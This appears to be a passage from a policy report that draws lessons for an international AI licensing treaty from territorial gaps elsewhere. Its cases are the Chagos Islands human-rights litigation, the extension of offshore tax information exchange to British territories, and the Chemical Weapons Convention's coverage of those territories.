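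Human Rights Watch and Minority Rights Group, which intervened in the case, argued that Article 56 was meant for territories with some self-government, where a state might reasonably wait for local agreement. Bermuda would then still need a declaration, but the Chagos Islands, which officials ran from London, would not. Britain objected that nobody could say exactly how much autonomy was enough, and that the answer might change from year to year. The interveners' reading fits the original argument for colonial clauses well, but Article 56 refers to "all or any" territories and does not mention autonomy.

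The Court left open whether *Al-Skeini* could be read as creating another route to jurisdiction in territories without a declaration. It said this reading would leave Article 56 "largely purposeless", but found it unnecessary to rule because the claims failed on other grounds.

### The Hoareau litigation

English courts have since closed that route, at least in cases before them. In 2016 the government decided not to support resettlement and offered the Chagossians about £40 million over ten years. Solange Hoareau, who had lived in exile in the Seychelles for almost half a century, and Olivier Bancoult, who had brought the earlier cases, challenged the decision. The High Court let the case proceed and, according to Landmark Chambers' *Divisional Court grants permission to challenge UK government's decision*, thought it arguable that *Al-Skeini* had undermined the 2008 House of Lords ruling.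 After a full hearing in 2019, it held that Article 56 ruled out the argument.

Later that month the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, advised that Britain had not lawfully completed the decolonisation of Mauritius and should end its administration of the islands. This gave the claimants a new argument on appeal. Article 56 applies to territories for whose international relations a state is responsible, and they argued that Britain could not rely on a responsibility it held unlawfully.

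The Court of Appeal (2020) dismissed the appeal, holding that Britain remained responsible for the islands' foreign relations at least until decolonisation was complete. The ICJ's opinion did not retroactively make everything Britain had done there unlawful, according to Twenty Essex's *Court of Appeal rejects international law challenge to UK decisions* (2020), an account from the chambers of two of the government's barristers. The judges said that "Article 56 applies and Article 1 is excluded", a blunter statement of how the two articles relate than the European Court had given.

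Monaghan (2021), in *Challenging the United Kingdom's Decision not to Support the Resettlement*, thought the claimants had made a strong case but found the result unsurprising given the European Court's earlier decisions. Other scholars argue that the right of peoples to self-determination has removed the basis of Article 56. The article was based on the assumption that a colonial power could judge when a people was ready for rights, which international law no longer accepts. This argument is a good reason for the parties to amend the Convention, but a weaker reason for judges to disregard an article that the parties have kept. No court has yet adopted the argument.

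Chagossians have continued to litigate, mostly without help from the Convention. In February 2026 four British citizens of Chagossian origin landed on one of the outer islands without permits. In March the territory's Supreme Court ruled the ban on living there irrational and quashed it (Cormacain, *Mandarin*, 2026). The territory's Court of Appeal reversed that ruling on 12 November, according to Le Mauricien's *Chagos* (2026), and the group said it would not leave. A 2025 agreement to return the islands to Mauritius was still not in force that September, according to Santos's *Chagos Islands Deal Review* (2026).

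### What carries over to an AI treaty

The rulings are most relevant to a treaty that defines jurisdiction broadly but also lets states choose which territories it covers. If an AI treaty bound each party in every place under its "jurisdiction or control" but also included a clause like Article 56, Britain could argue from these cases that the choice of territories prevails. Drafters who wanted the treaty to apply wherever a state has control would have to leave the clause out or state that the "jurisdiction or control" provision takes priority.

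The Court's refusal to consider where officials made decisions applies less directly to AI treaties. The Court was interpreting a duty towards people in a particular place, whereas an AI treaty could regulate a party's companies wherever they operate.

Enforcement is also different. All these cases exist because individuals could bring them, and the AI Convention gives individuals no such right.

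| | European Convention on Human Rights | UN Covenant on Civil and Political Rights | AI Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of territories | State adds each one by declaration | No clause | State may specify them, and add others later |
| British territory that Britain does not name | Not covered | Disputed: Britain says no, the UN committee has said yes of the Chagos Islands | Probably not covered |
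| Can people there complain internationally? | Only if Britain accepts this separately | No, because Britain has not joined the complaints procedure | No |
| Who settles a dispute about coverage? | A court with binding powers | A committee without them | The parties, by negotiation |

If an AI treaty had no court, other governments would have to object to a gap in it themselves. They might have more reason to do so than they did over the Chagos Islands, because a dangerous model trained in an uncovered territory could harm people in any country. The gap in the European Convention harmed the islanders but barely affected the other parties, and Mauritius, the state with the greatest interest, was not a party.

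A gap in an AI treaty could also grow, unlike the Convention's gap in the Chagos Islands. Fewer than a thousand people lived there when Britain decided to remove them, and nobody would move to a territory to have fewer rights. But a company could choose to train a model in an uncovered territory to avoid a licence, provided the territory had enough power and network capacity.

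## Tax: how offshore centres were brought into information exchange

Tax provides the best measurements of activity moving through territorial gaps. Since 2005, governments have used three successive systems to tax money that their residents keep in offshore centres, places whose banks and companies mainly serve foreigners. Many of these centres are dependent territories, such as Jersey and the Cayman Islands. After each change, economists found that some of the money had moved to places or legal forms that the new rules did not cover. The gaps have since narrowed a great deal, and the largest one left is in a sovereign state, the United States. Pressure from abroad closed most of the others, while a British law meant to compel the territories has worked slowly.

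### The Savings Directive of 2003

In the early 2000s a German who kept savings in Jersey could easily avoid German tax on the interest, because Jersey's banks did not report it to Germany. Some EU countries offered the same secrecy. The Savings Directive (Council of the European Union, *Council Directive 2003/48/EC*, 2003) required banks in each member state to report the interest they paid to individuals living in other member states. For a transitional period, Austria, Belgium and Luxembourg could instead deduct a tax from the interest.

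The directive applied only where the EU's founding treaty applied, which left out Jersey and the Cayman Islands. Its preamble warned that "capital flight towards these countries and territories" could defeat its purpose. The Council of the European Union therefore made the member states' duties conditional. Under Article 17, those duties would start on 1 January 2005 only if Switzerland and four other small European states applied equivalent measures from the same date, and if the Crown Dependencies and the member states' Caribbean territories applied the same measures as the member states.

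None of this bound the territories in law. In June 2003 a British MP asked about a ruling by the president of the EU's Court of First Instance that the directive did not require this of them. The Treasury minister, Dawn Primarolo, replied that the directive did not apply directly to the territories but would not take effect until they had arrangements to apply the same measures (Hansard 2003). According to a European Parliament record, the EU's governments also asked the member states concerned to make sure their territories joined. If the Cayman Islands had refused, the system would have stalled, and the other member states would have blamed Britain.

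The condition delayed the directive's start by six months. In July 2004 the Council of the European Union (2004) recorded that the necessary measures would not be in force in time, and the directive took effect on 1 July 2005. It started on that day everywhere, including in ten British and Dutch territories: Jersey, Guernsey, the Isle of Man, Anguilla, the British Virgin Islands, the Cayman Islands, Montserrat, the Turks and Caicos Islands, Aruba and the Netherlands Antilles.

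An AI treaty could use the same device and enter into force only once the parties had extended it to every territory on a list. Any one of those territories could then delay the treaty for everyone, so the drafters would probably want a deadline after which it would enter into force anyway.

### Where the money went in 2005

Most of the offshore centres chose to deduct a tax and keep their customers' names secret. The rate was 15% of the interest at first, rising to 20% in 2008 and 35% in 2011, and three quarters of the revenue went to the saver's home country. At the 15% rate, if a German earned €3,000 of interest in a Jersey account, the bank deducted €450 and Germany received €337.50 without learning who had paid it. Savers who let the bank report their interest had no tax deducted, so the tax affected only people who were hiding their accounts.

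Account holders could avoid the directive in several ways. It covered individuals, so an account in the name of a company or trust generally fell outside it. It covered interest but not the returns on some financial products designed to replace it. It also did not apply in Hong Kong, Singapore, Panama or the Bahamas.

*Tax evasion and Swiss bank deposits* (Johannesen, 2014) measured how savers responded to the directive. It used confidential figures from the Bank for International Settlements, which collects statistics from central banks, on how much the residents of each country held in the banks of each other country. The directive affected EU residents with Swiss accounts but not other foreign holders, such as Brazilians, so Johannesen compared the two groups' deposits from 2003 to 2007. They grew at similar rates until 2005. EU residents' deposits then fell by 30 to 40% relative to the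 others between three months before and three months after the directive took effect.

In Luxembourg and the three Crown Dependencies combined, the fall was mostly between 15 and 30%, but in the most demanding versions of the calculation it was about 7% and not statistically significant. Johannesen suggests that investment funds, which the directive did not tax, owned more of the deposits there.

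Very little of the money seems to have returned to savers' home countries. EU residents' deposits in Macao and Panama, the two offshore centres outside the directive for which the study had figures, roughly quadrupled on the estimates that Johannesen considers more reliable. But they started from almost nothing, so the increase accounts for only a small part of what left Switzerland. Panamanian companies' deposits in Swiss banks rose by between about 60 and 130%, apparently because savers had bought companies in Panama and made them the owners of their accounts. EU savers allowed their banks to report only 6% of Swiss interest in 2005 and 11% in 2007.

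The Panamanian companies are the most worrying case for an AI treaty, because the money in those accounts stayed in Zurich and only the owner's name changed. If a treaty covered companies by their place of registration, an operator might do the same with a data centre by selling it on paper to a company in an uncovered territory.

The European Commission drew heavily on Johannesen's results when it evaluated the directive in 2012, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Economist spots tax haven loophole in EU legislation*. The EU then adopted an amendment, reprinted by Lexploria, that required banks to look through certain companies and trusts to the people behind them. The EU repealed the whole directive in 2015, before the amendment took effect, because a wider system was replacing it.

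### Agreements to answer requests

While the Savings Directive was in force, rich countries also pushed offshore centres to sign bilateral agreements to exchange tax information. The Crown Dependencies signed theirs under entrustment from Britain, according to the UK Government's *Fact sheet on the UK's relationship with the Crown Dependencies*. These agreements covered accounts held through companies, but they provided information only on request. France, for example, had to name a taxpayer and give a well-documented reason for suspecting them. It could not ask Jersey for a list of all French residents with accounts there.

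Few governments could meet that test often. Johannesen and Zucman (2014) note in *The End of Bank Secrecy?* that the United States made only 894 requests under more than 80 treaties from 2006 to 2010. In 2008, one Swiss bank admitted to having over 19,000 American customers with undeclared accounts.

Most offshore centres had refused to sign agreements to exchange tax information until April 2009, when the G20 group of large economies threatened them with sanctions. They signed more than 300 by the end of the year. Soon afterwards, one of France's richest people and a wealth manager were taped discussing two undeclared Swiss accounts worth $160 million. France and Switzerland had just agreed to exchange information. The manager suggested moving the money to Hong Kong, Singapore or Uruguay, none of which had committed to exchanging information with France.

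Johannesen and Zucman used the same kind of deposit figures, for 13 offshore centres from late 2003 to mid-2011, to find out how common this was. They looked at deposits before and after a pair of places, such as France and Switzerland, had an agreement, and compared the change with that in pairs without one. An agreement reduced deposits by about 11%. If tax evaders owned half of the deposits, as the economists assumed, their holdings fell by about 22%.

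The total held in offshore centres stayed at around $2.7 trillion. Each further agreement a country signed raised its residents' deposits by about 1.2% in every centre with which it had no agreement, and by about 1.8% if that centre was also outside the Savings Directive. Centres that already had an agreement with that country gained nothing. Guernsey signed 19 agreements that met international standards and its deposits fell by 15%, while Cyprus signed two and its deposits rose by 60%. Jersey's banks lost the equivalent of 4% of all offshore deposits, and Hong Kong's gained about 2.5%.

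The finding is fairly strong, because deposits between banks, which have nothing to do with personal tax evasion, did not respond to the agreements. But the economists could no longer detect the shift between centres when they also allowed for separate yearly trends in each centre and each saver's country. The figures also do not track individual sums, so they do not prove that Jersey's lost deposits went to Hong Kong.

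A centre that signed early therefore lost business to those that waited, which gave every centre a reason to sign as few agreements as possible. Johannesen and Zucman concluded that one agreement covering everyone at once would work better. The same incentive could arise if Britain extended an AI treaty to its territories one at a time. Bermuda's government, for example, might reasonably object to joining before the Cayman Islands.

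### The tax assistance convention

A single existing treaty, the 1988 Convention on Mutual Administrative Assistance in Tax Matters, could support such a system. A 2010 protocol had opened it to countries outside Europe and the OECD, a group of mostly rich states. Britain's prime minister, David Cameron, pressed the territories to join before he hosted a G8 summit in June 2013. That November the Council of Europe, one of the convention's depositaries, received notices extending it to Anguilla, the British Virgin Islands, Gibraltar and the Isle of Man. The extensions took effect in March 2014.

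Each territory joined on its own terms, which the UK Government's *United Kingdom Treaty Action Bulletin for November 2013* (2013) sets out. All four refused to help collect other countries' tax debts. Gibraltar and the Isle of Man also refused to deliver foreign tax documents to people living there. Each of the four named its own official, such as Anguilla's permanent secretary for finance, to deal with requests, and defined who counted as one of its nationals.

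The Isle of Man can tell France about a French taxpayer's account, but it does not have to collect what the taxpayer owes. The AI Convention offers much less of this flexibility because it bans nearly all reservations. A stricter AI treaty might persuade hesitant territories to join by letting them accept reporting duties first and, for example, foreign inspectors later, though a territory might then keep the reservation that mattered most.

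### How automatic exchange works

The tax assistance convention became the main legal basis for the Common Reporting Standard, which the OECD published in 2014. A place joins by signing an agreement between tax authorities and then passing a law that requires its banks to collect the information. If a Spanish resident opens an account in the Cayman Islands, the system works as follows:

1. The bank establishes where the customer lives for tax purposes.
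2. If the customer is a company, the bank decides whether it is active, meaning that it runs a real business, or passive, meaning that it mainly holds investments. A passive company must identify its owners.
3. The bank reports the balance, interest, dividends and proceeds from sales to the Cayman tax authority.
4. The Cayman authority sends the information to Spain once a year.
5. Spain's tax authority matches it to a taxpayer and compares it with the tax return.

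Spain no longer needs to suspect someone before it can receive tax information about them from the Cayman Islands. It also doesn't need a separate treaty with the Cayman Islands, because both have joined the same agreement.

| | Savings Directive | Agreements on request | Common Reporting Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| First applied | 2005 | Mostly from 2009 | 2016 or 2017 |
| What sets it off | Interest paid to an individual | A request about a named taxpayer | Any reportable account, every year |
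| Account owned by a shell company | Usually outside | Covered | Covered if the bank classes the company as passive |
| Places covered | EU members and 15 offshore centres | Only pairs that had signed | 125 tax administrations in 2025 |
| Main places outside | Hong Kong, Singapore, Panama | Any centre without an agreement with the saver's country | United States |

The British territories were quick to join. *Cross-Border Tax Evasion after the Common Reporting Standard* (Casi, Spengel and Stage, 2018) lists when each place published its law. Gibraltar did so in October 2014, almost six months before the United Kingdom. The Cayman Islands and the Isle of Man followed in October 2015, and Jersey and Guernsey on 1 December, all before Germany and France. A small territory can evidently legislate quickly when its main industry depends on doing so.

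### Deposits move to the United States

The United States has its own system, FATCA, under which foreign banks report accounts held by Americans. It has not joined the Common Reporting Standard, so it does not automatically send other countries all the information the standard requires.

Casi and colleagues studied deposits owned by residents of EU and OECD countries from late 2014 to September 2017. When an offshore centre passed its reporting law, deposits there fell by 11.9% compared with those in other countries, or about $46 billion. Excluding centres in the EU, where the Savings Directive had already had its effect, the fall was 27.9%. Deposits in the United States rose by 10.9%, or about $60 billion, around the time most countries began collecting information.

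The two sums are not necessarily the same money. Casi and colleagues could not measure how much savers moved back to their home countries, and the period they studied ends in the month when tax authorities first exchanged information. A later summary by the EU Tax Observatory, a research group in Paris, reports that offshore deposits fell by an average of 25% under automatic exchange, and that agreements to exchange information only on request had much smaller effects.

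A different EU rule, which makes advisers disclose aggressive tax schemes, also seems to have moved money. Casi, Mardan and Muddasani found in *So close and yet so far* (2022) that deposits fell in EU countries that enforced the rule strongly and rose in places where advisers had weaker duties to report.

Governments spent more than a decade bringing Jersey, the Cayman Islands and dozens of other centres into information exchange, but money then shifted to the United States, the world's largest financial centre. Similarly, if a major AI power stayed outside a licensing treaty, closing the gap in Bermuda would do little to stop companies from moving to avoid the treaty's rules.

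### How much is still hidden

In at least one country, automatic exchange has made most offshore accounts visible to the tax authority. *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency?* (Parrinello 2026) reports research with the Danish tax authority, which estimated that automatic exchange closed about 70% of Denmark's offshore tax gap. Before the reforms, savers hid more than 90% of offshore wealth from their tax authorities. Denmark has a capable tax administration, so other countries have probably gained less.

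A leak from a bank in the Isle of Man suggests one reason. The bank did not have to report 81% of the wealth that customers from participating countries held there. It could leave the reporting to investment funds, trust companies and other small firms. Some customers controlled the firms that were meant to report on them, so those customers were in effect responsible for reporting themselves.

Enforcement makes a large difference. Parrinello cites a study by Alstadsæter and three colleagues, who found that savers brought up to 73% more money home from offshore centres that enforced the standard strongly. Where enforcement was weak, they found no response. The 2024 version of the study, *Lost in Information* (Alstadsæter, Casi and colleagues), used detailed records of bank transfers to Norway. Similarly, extending an AI treaty to a territory without a working inspector might achieve nothing.

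Some savers also moved their money into property, which the standard does not yet cover. Parrinello reports that about 9% of the money that left tax havens between 2013 and 2016, some $45 billion, went into British real estate.

*Global Offshore Wealth, 2001–2023* (Faye, Godar and colleagues, 2025) finds that offshore wealth has barely changed relative to the world economy since 2001. Switzerland's share has fallen, while the shares of Asian centres, the United Kingdom and the United States have grown. *Offshore Wealth and Uneven Transparency* (Godar and Vergara, 2026) puts the total at around 7% of the world's household financial wealth.

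*Brittiska skattebetalare har över en biljon pund i skatteparadis* (Stenlund, 2026), citing The Guardian, reports that UK taxpayers held more than £1 trillion in offshore accounts in 2024, according to the British tax authority's figures. Keeping money offshore is legal if the owner declares it, so the total is little indication of evasion. The authority can probably count the money only because foreign banks now report it.

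Estimates of what remains untaxed differ widely. Oxfam's *$3.55 trillion may be hidden in offshore tax havens* gives a figure of about 3.2% of world output. Its method note gives a range of $1.99 trillion to $4.88 trillion for 2024, assuming that the untaxed share has not changed since 2022 (Oxfam, 2026). Tax Justice Network's *State of Tax Justice 2025 Methodology Offshore Tax Evasion* (2025) estimates $13.6 trillion for 2021 from mismatches between countries' financial statistics. Oxfam's range fits the Danish evidence better, but both organisations campaign for higher taxes on the rich, and nobody can check these totals directly.

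### Blacklists

The threat that produced the 2009 agreements came with an OECD list of 42 centres that did not meet its standard. The OECD said that each centre needed at least 12 agreements to comply. Within five days, all of them had promised to sign.

The target was easy to game because any agreement counted, whoever the partner was. Almost a third of the agreements that offshore centres signed in 2009 were with each other. An agreement between Jersey and the British Virgin Islands does not help France find its taxpayers, and Johannesen and Zucman found that such agreements had no effect on deposits.

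The EU has published its own list since December 2017, with more specific demands, including that a place should not attract company profits without real business activity. Jersey, Guernsey, the Isle of Man, Bermuda, the British Virgin Islands and the Cayman Islands all passed laws on this at the end of 2018. The EU still listed the Cayman Islands in February 2020 over their rules on investment funds, and removed them that October after they changed the rules. It listed the British Virgin Islands in February 2023 over how they exchanged information on request, and removed them eight months later.

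The list has worked less well elsewhere. Anguilla joined it in October 2022 and was still there three years later. Guam, American Samoa and the US Virgin Islands have been on it longer. The United States has never been listed, although it has not adopted the Common Reporting Standard. A blacklist for AI would probably be just as selective, since governments seldom threaten a country whose market or protection they need.

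### The British law on company owners

Britain tried compulsion on a related problem, hidden company ownership. A 2018 Act required ministers to draft an order on public registers of company owners by the end of 2020. The registers would let anyone see who owned a company in the British Virgin Islands, including one that held a Swiss bank account. The Act covered the Overseas Territories but not the Crown Dependencies.

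UK ministers published a draft order in December 2020 but did not bring it into force. They gave the territories until the end of 2023 to open their registers of company owners to the public voluntarily. In November 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about Luxembourg, that opening such a register to everybody violated the right to privacy. The ruling did not bind the territories, but several of them used it to argue for limited access.

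By the end of 2024, Gibraltar and Montserrat had fully public registers. The Cayman Islands and the British Virgin Islands, which have far more companies, chose to limit access to people with a legitimate interest, such as journalists investigating financial crime. The British Virgin Islands, the territory that mattered most to the policy, then missed a June 2025 deadline for even this limited access. Seven years after Parliament acted, they had not complied, and the UK government had not used its power.

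### The global minimum tax

The minimum tax puts a different kind of pressure on territories because it does not need their cooperation. In 2021, more than 130 governments agreed that multinational groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million should pay at least 15% tax on their profits in each place they operate. If a territory charges less, another government, usually that of the country where the parent company is based, can collect the difference.

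Suppose a French group makes a profit of €100 million in Bermuda, which does not tax it. France can then collect €15 million, ignoring the deductions the rules allow. If Bermuda introduces a 15% tax, it collects the €15 million instead, and the group pays no more than before. Bermuda, Jersey, Guernsey and the Isle of Man had resisted taxing most company profits for decades, but all four began to charge large groups 15% in January 2025, once refusing would have let other countries collect the money.

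The Cayman Islands and the British Virgin Islands did not follow with such a tax at the time, perhaps because they valued their reputation for having no corporate tax more than the revenue. Bou Mansour reported in *EU losing €8 billion to UK tax haven empire* in November 2026 that British-linked havens again dominate the Tax Justice Network's ranking of corporate tax havens.

The United States weakened the system. In January 2026 the participating governments agreed to exempt groups with an American parent from the rules that let other countries collect the difference, on the grounds that the United States has its own minimum tax on foreign profits. Bermuda can still tax an American group's local profits, but if it stopped, France could no longer collect the difference. Bermuda therefore has less reason to keep the tax for those groups.

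An AI treaty could copy the basic design. If Bermuda did not license a training run, the parent company's country would have to. A company would then gain nothing by choosing Bermuda unless it also moved its parent to a country outside the treaty.

A planned UN convention on tax cooperation may soon raise the question of coverage again. Governments are due to agree its text in mid-2027, according to Tax Justice Network's *The State of Tax Justice 2026* (2026). Unless the text says otherwise, Britain could ratify the convention without including the Cayman Islands.

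### Which pressure worked

Restricting access to a market was probably the most effective form of pressure, but few governments have a large enough market to use it. Under FATCA, a foreign bank that refuses to report its American customers loses 30% of certain payments from the United States. By 2022, FATCA agreements covered 113 countries, although the United States gave much less information than it received. A ban on exporting chips to places outside an AI treaty, like the Kigali Amendment's trade ban, would create similar pressure, as would a ban on buying AI services from those places.

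Blacklists were the fastest way to bring offshore centres into information exchange. They worked best when the EU asked a territory to pass a particular law and took it off the list once it had done so. The OECD's 2009 list led territories to sign information exchange agreements quickly, but many of those agreements were worthless.

Britain had more success persuading its territories than legislating for them. It helped bring them into the Savings Directive and the tax assistance convention without forcing either on them. In both cases the territories also faced pressure from other governments, and they could expect their competitors to join at about the same time. They had no such assurance under the register law. A territory that opened its register first risked losing companies to Delaware or Panama, and Britain did not punish delay.

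It is harder to judge how much concern for reputation mattered. The Crown Dependencies told a British review of EU powers that they voluntarily followed EU rules in several areas, including sanctions and money laundering, and valued EU recognition of places that met its standards (Crown Dependencies' *UK Review of the Balance of Competencies with the EU*). A good reputation helps Jersey's banks attract respectable customers. But Jersey also faced a constant threat of sanctions, so reputation was not its only reason for starting to report accounts to foreign governments.

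### Does computing move as easily as deposits?

The percentages in these studies are a poor forecast of how much AI training would leave a country that began to license it, because deposits are easier to move than data centres. A saver can move a deposit in a day at almost no cost, and even a small gain can be enough reason to do so. The €450 deducted from the German's interest in 2005 was less than half a percent of the savings in the account, although the rate of deduction was due to rise. Moving a data centre costs far more, and building a new one takes much longer than the six months in which Swiss deposits fell.

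Other parts of the business could move nearly as fast as money. A developer could rent computing power in an existing data centre in an uncovered territory and send its data there. It could copy a finished model to a server abroad in hours. It could also register a new company in the territory and transfer ownership of the model to it, much as savers did with their Swiss accounts. A treaty that applied where the machines are would be harder to escape than one that applied where their owner is registered.

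A small gap could also do more harm in AI licensing than in tax. A tax system that misses a tenth of deposits can still tax the rest, but if a licensing system misses one training run in ten, that run could produce the dangerous model the system was meant to prevent. However, only a few companies can train the largest models, whereas offshore banks have millions of customers. Inspectors would therefore have far fewer parties to watch, and might notice a company moving before it had finished.

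## The Chemical Weapons Convention in the British territories

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the development, production, possession and use of chemical weapons, and 193 states have joined it. Its wording can cover dependent territories without naming them, unlike that of the tax agreements. Britain nevertheless waited until October 2005, more than eight years after the convention entered into force, to extend it to Jersey, Bermuda and its other territories. The delay probably left very little chemical weapons activity outside the ban. Inspections are harder to extend than bans, because governments sometimes disagree about which of them should let the inspectors in.

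### What Article VII adds

Article I forbids each party from ever making or using chemical weapons itself, anywhere. Article VII sets out what each party must do about the conduct of others.

| Words in Article VII | What the party must do | What the words add |
|---|---|---|
| "anywhere on its territory" | Make the banned acts a crime | The ordinary case, such as a factory in Manchester |
| "any other place under its jurisdiction" | Make the banned acts a crime | Places where it has legal authority without their being part of its territory, such as a ship flying its flag |
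| "any place under its control" | Not permit the banned acts | Places it holds in fact, whoever has legal title, such as a leased base or an occupied town |
| "undertaken anywhere by natural persons, possessing its nationality" | Make the banned acts a crime | Its citizens abroad, such as a British chemist in Panama |

Sims (2003), in *The Importance of National Implementing Legislation for the Chemical Weapons Convention*, argued that the duty on places under a party's control is as strict as the other duties, although it looks weaker because it does not mention criminal law. He read the duty to "not permit" something as requiring a state to act against it, much as the older Biological Weapons Convention requires parties to "prohibit and prevent".

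Article VII requires states to apply their criminal law to their nationals abroad, but this duty covers only individuals. If a company registered in Jersey made nerve gas in a country outside the convention, the article would not require any state to prosecute the company. Britain closed this gap in its own law. An AI treaty that copied the article would leave a larger gap, because companies train nearly all large models.

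The duties are meant to overlap. If a French chemist made a nerve agent on an American base in Germany, the United States would have to stop the work because it controls the base, Germany because the base is on its territory, and France because of the chemist's nationality.

### From ratification to extension

Britain ratified the convention on 13 May 1996. The UK Parliament implemented it through the *Chemical Weapons Act 1996*, which let ministers extend any of the Act's provisions to the Channel Islands, the Isle of Man or "any colony" by Order in Council. Ministers could have made these Orders before the convention entered into force, but they took much longer.

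| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 13 May 1996 | Britain ratifies |
| 16 September 1996 | The Act takes effect in the United Kingdom |
| 29 April 1997 | The convention enters into force |
| 17 December 1998 | The Act takes effect in the Isle of Man |
| 21 December 1998 | The Act takes effect in Jersey |
| 1 April 2000 | The Act takes effect in Guernsey |
| 22 April 2005 | The Act takes effect in the Overseas Territories |
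| 26 October 2005 | Britain extends its ratification to all of them |

The dates for the Crown Dependencies come from the UK Government's *Chemical Weapons Act 1996 (Isle of Man) Order 1998* and matching orders for Jersey and Guernsey. Each dependency had its law in place more than five years before Britain told the depositary. Officials probably held back notice for Jersey until Pitcairn was also ready because they wanted to send one notice for every territory.

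Britain extended its ratification of the Chemical Weapons Convention to the places "for whose international relations the United Kingdom is responsible". It listed them by name: the three Crown Dependencies and all fourteen Overseas Territories, including the uninhabited ones. The United Nations, as depositary, publishes Britain's notice in its record of the convention.

The Netherlands was much quicker. It ratified for its European part in 1995 and added the Netherlands Antilles and Aruba on 28 April 1997, the day before the convention entered into force. The treaty therefore did not make the delay in the British territories unavoidable.

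### Was Britain bound there before 2005?

The Chemical Weapons Convention has no article that lets a party choose which of its territories are covered, and it forbids reservations to its articles. Bermuda was under British jurisdiction, so on a plain reading of Article VII Britain had to ban chemical weapons there from April 1997. The European Court of Human Rights rejected a similar argument from the Chagossians, but it relied on a clause in the European Convention on Human Rights that lets states choose which territories are covered.

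Britain would reply that Article VII sets out what a party must do in the places its ratification covers, and that British ratifications cover only the territories they name. The conduct of other states supports this. The Netherlands also ratified for some of its territories first and others later. The UN recorded both countries' later extensions, and the UN record contains no complaint that Britain had left territories out.

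No court seems to have decided whether the Convention bound Britain in the Overseas Territories. The text suggests that it did, but a court might give more weight to what the parties did in practice. If Britain was bound, it was in breach until April 2005, because it had not made the banned acts a crime for everyone in the territories. An AI treaty that relied only on the same phrase, "jurisdiction or control", could leave the same doubt, and a state could still argue that it had left a territory out.

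### What could have escaped

Suppose somebody had set up a laboratory in Bermuda to make a nerve agent.

| | In 2001 | In 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| A Bermudian makes it | A crime under the 1996 Act, which covered British nationals abroad, including citizens of the territories | A crime that Bermuda's courts could try |
| A Canadian makes it | Outside the British Act, but Canada had a duty to punish its own nationals | A crime that Bermuda's courts could try |
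| A Bermudian company makes it | Outside the British Act | A crime that Bermuda's courts could try |
| A firm holds a small amount for medical research | No licence needed under the Act | The governor must license it |
| International inspectors want to visit | No right of entry under the Act | The governor can authorise entry |

The laws on nationals therefore closed much of the gap in the ban, but their effectiveness depended on each country's legislation. Sims reported that by February 2003 only 42 parties, or 28%, had laws covering all the key areas. A chemist from one of the other parties might have broken no chemical weapons law in Bermuda, although ordinary local laws on poisons or murder could still have applied.

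There is no sign that anyone used the gap. When Britain's territories came under the convention, the number of organisations reporting chemical activities did not jump. The UK Government's *Annual Report 2007 Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act 1996* (2008) counts 134 that reported large-scale production of organic chemicals in 2005, 134 in 2006 and 125 in 2007. The numbers for the more dangerous listed chemicals were also flat or falling. This is weak evidence, because the report describes them all as UK organisations and may not have counted the territories. A better reason to think that little escaped regulation is that most of these islands had hardly any chemical industry.

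The same delay of eight and a half years would be riskier for AI. A company can build a data centre in a year or two, and the site needs no local industry beyond power and a network connection. The delay would also be longer than the time since OpenAI released GPT-3, one of the first commercial large language models, in 2020.

### The 2005 order and the national authority

The UK Government's *Chemical Weapons (Overseas Territories) Order 2005* set out complete regulations for the Overseas Territories in one document. Anyone who makes or uses a chemical weapon there faces up to life in prison. The order covers the actions of British nationals anywhere in the world and, unlike Article VII, the foreign activities of companies registered in a territory. Separate schedules adapt the law for Bermuda, the Turks and Caicos Islands, Pitcairn, the Cyprus bases, and the Antarctic and Indian Ocean territories.

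The order gives most of the powers to the governor, whom London appoints, rather than to the elected government. The governor can license the most dangerous chemicals, order anyone to supply information the convention requires, and make regulations requiring people likely to hold such information to identify themselves. An AI regulator would need similar powers to find out who runs large computing clusters in a territory.

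An inspection under the order works as follows:

1. The governor issues an authorisation that describes the area and names the inspectors.
2. The inspectors can then use the rights of entry that the convention gives them. An official escort accompanies them, and the police may use reasonable force to help.
3. The site's occupier can ask to see the authorisation but cannot challenge it in court until the inspection is over.
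4. Anyone who wilfully obstructs the inspectors commits an offence.

The ban on early court challenges would matter a great deal for AI, because without it the owner of a data centre in the Cayman Islands could ask a judge to delay an inspection until a training run finished.

Expertise is harder to supply than legal powers, and Britain provides it centrally. According to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026), one office in London, the UK National Authority, is responsible for the convention in the United Kingdom, the Crown Dependencies and the Overseas Territories. The office collects information from about 350 organisations a year and reports it to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the treaty's inspection body in The Hague. Montserrat therefore does not need its own chemical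 weapons specialist.

The office may have taken on this role gradually. The report for 2007, two years after the extension, still described it as implementing the convention "in the UK". By 2018 its parent department included the dependencies and territories in that description (BEIS, 2018).

It is hard to tell how well the system works in the territories, because it may never have been used much there. The OPCW carried out 227 inspections under Britain's responsibility from 1997 to 2025, but the department's figures do not separate any territory from the United Kingdom. Of the five inspections in 2025, two were at the Porton Down defence laboratory in England and three were at industrial plants. The design is still attractive for AI, because a territory with one large data centre could rely on inspectors and engineers in London while its governor supplied the legal authority.

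### Objections to the extension

Because Britain named the territories, old sovereignty disputes entered the treaty's records. On 14 November 2005, less than three weeks after Britain's notice, Argentina rejected the extension to the Falkland Islands, South Georgia and the South Sandwich Islands, which it considers its own territory. It also rejected the extension to the British Antarctic Territory, which overlaps with an Argentine claim. Britain replied in April 2006 that it had "no doubts" about its sovereignty.

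In January 2020, Mauritius objected to Britain's extension of the Chemical Weapons Convention and other treaties to the British Indian Ocean Territory. According to the text in the Dutch Treaty Database, Mauritius relied on the International Court of Justice's 2019 advisory opinion and on a General Assembly resolution, adopted by 116 votes to 6, that had given Britain six months to leave. It also called on every other party to reject the extension.

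Neither objection created a gap in the ban, because Argentina, Mauritius and Britain have all joined the convention. Whichever of them has title to the islands must prohibit chemical weapons there. Even if every state accepted Mauritius's argument, Britain would still have to prevent banned activity on the islands for as long as it controlled them. A treaty that referred only to "territory" would give Britain an excuse not to act on islands it had been told were not its own.

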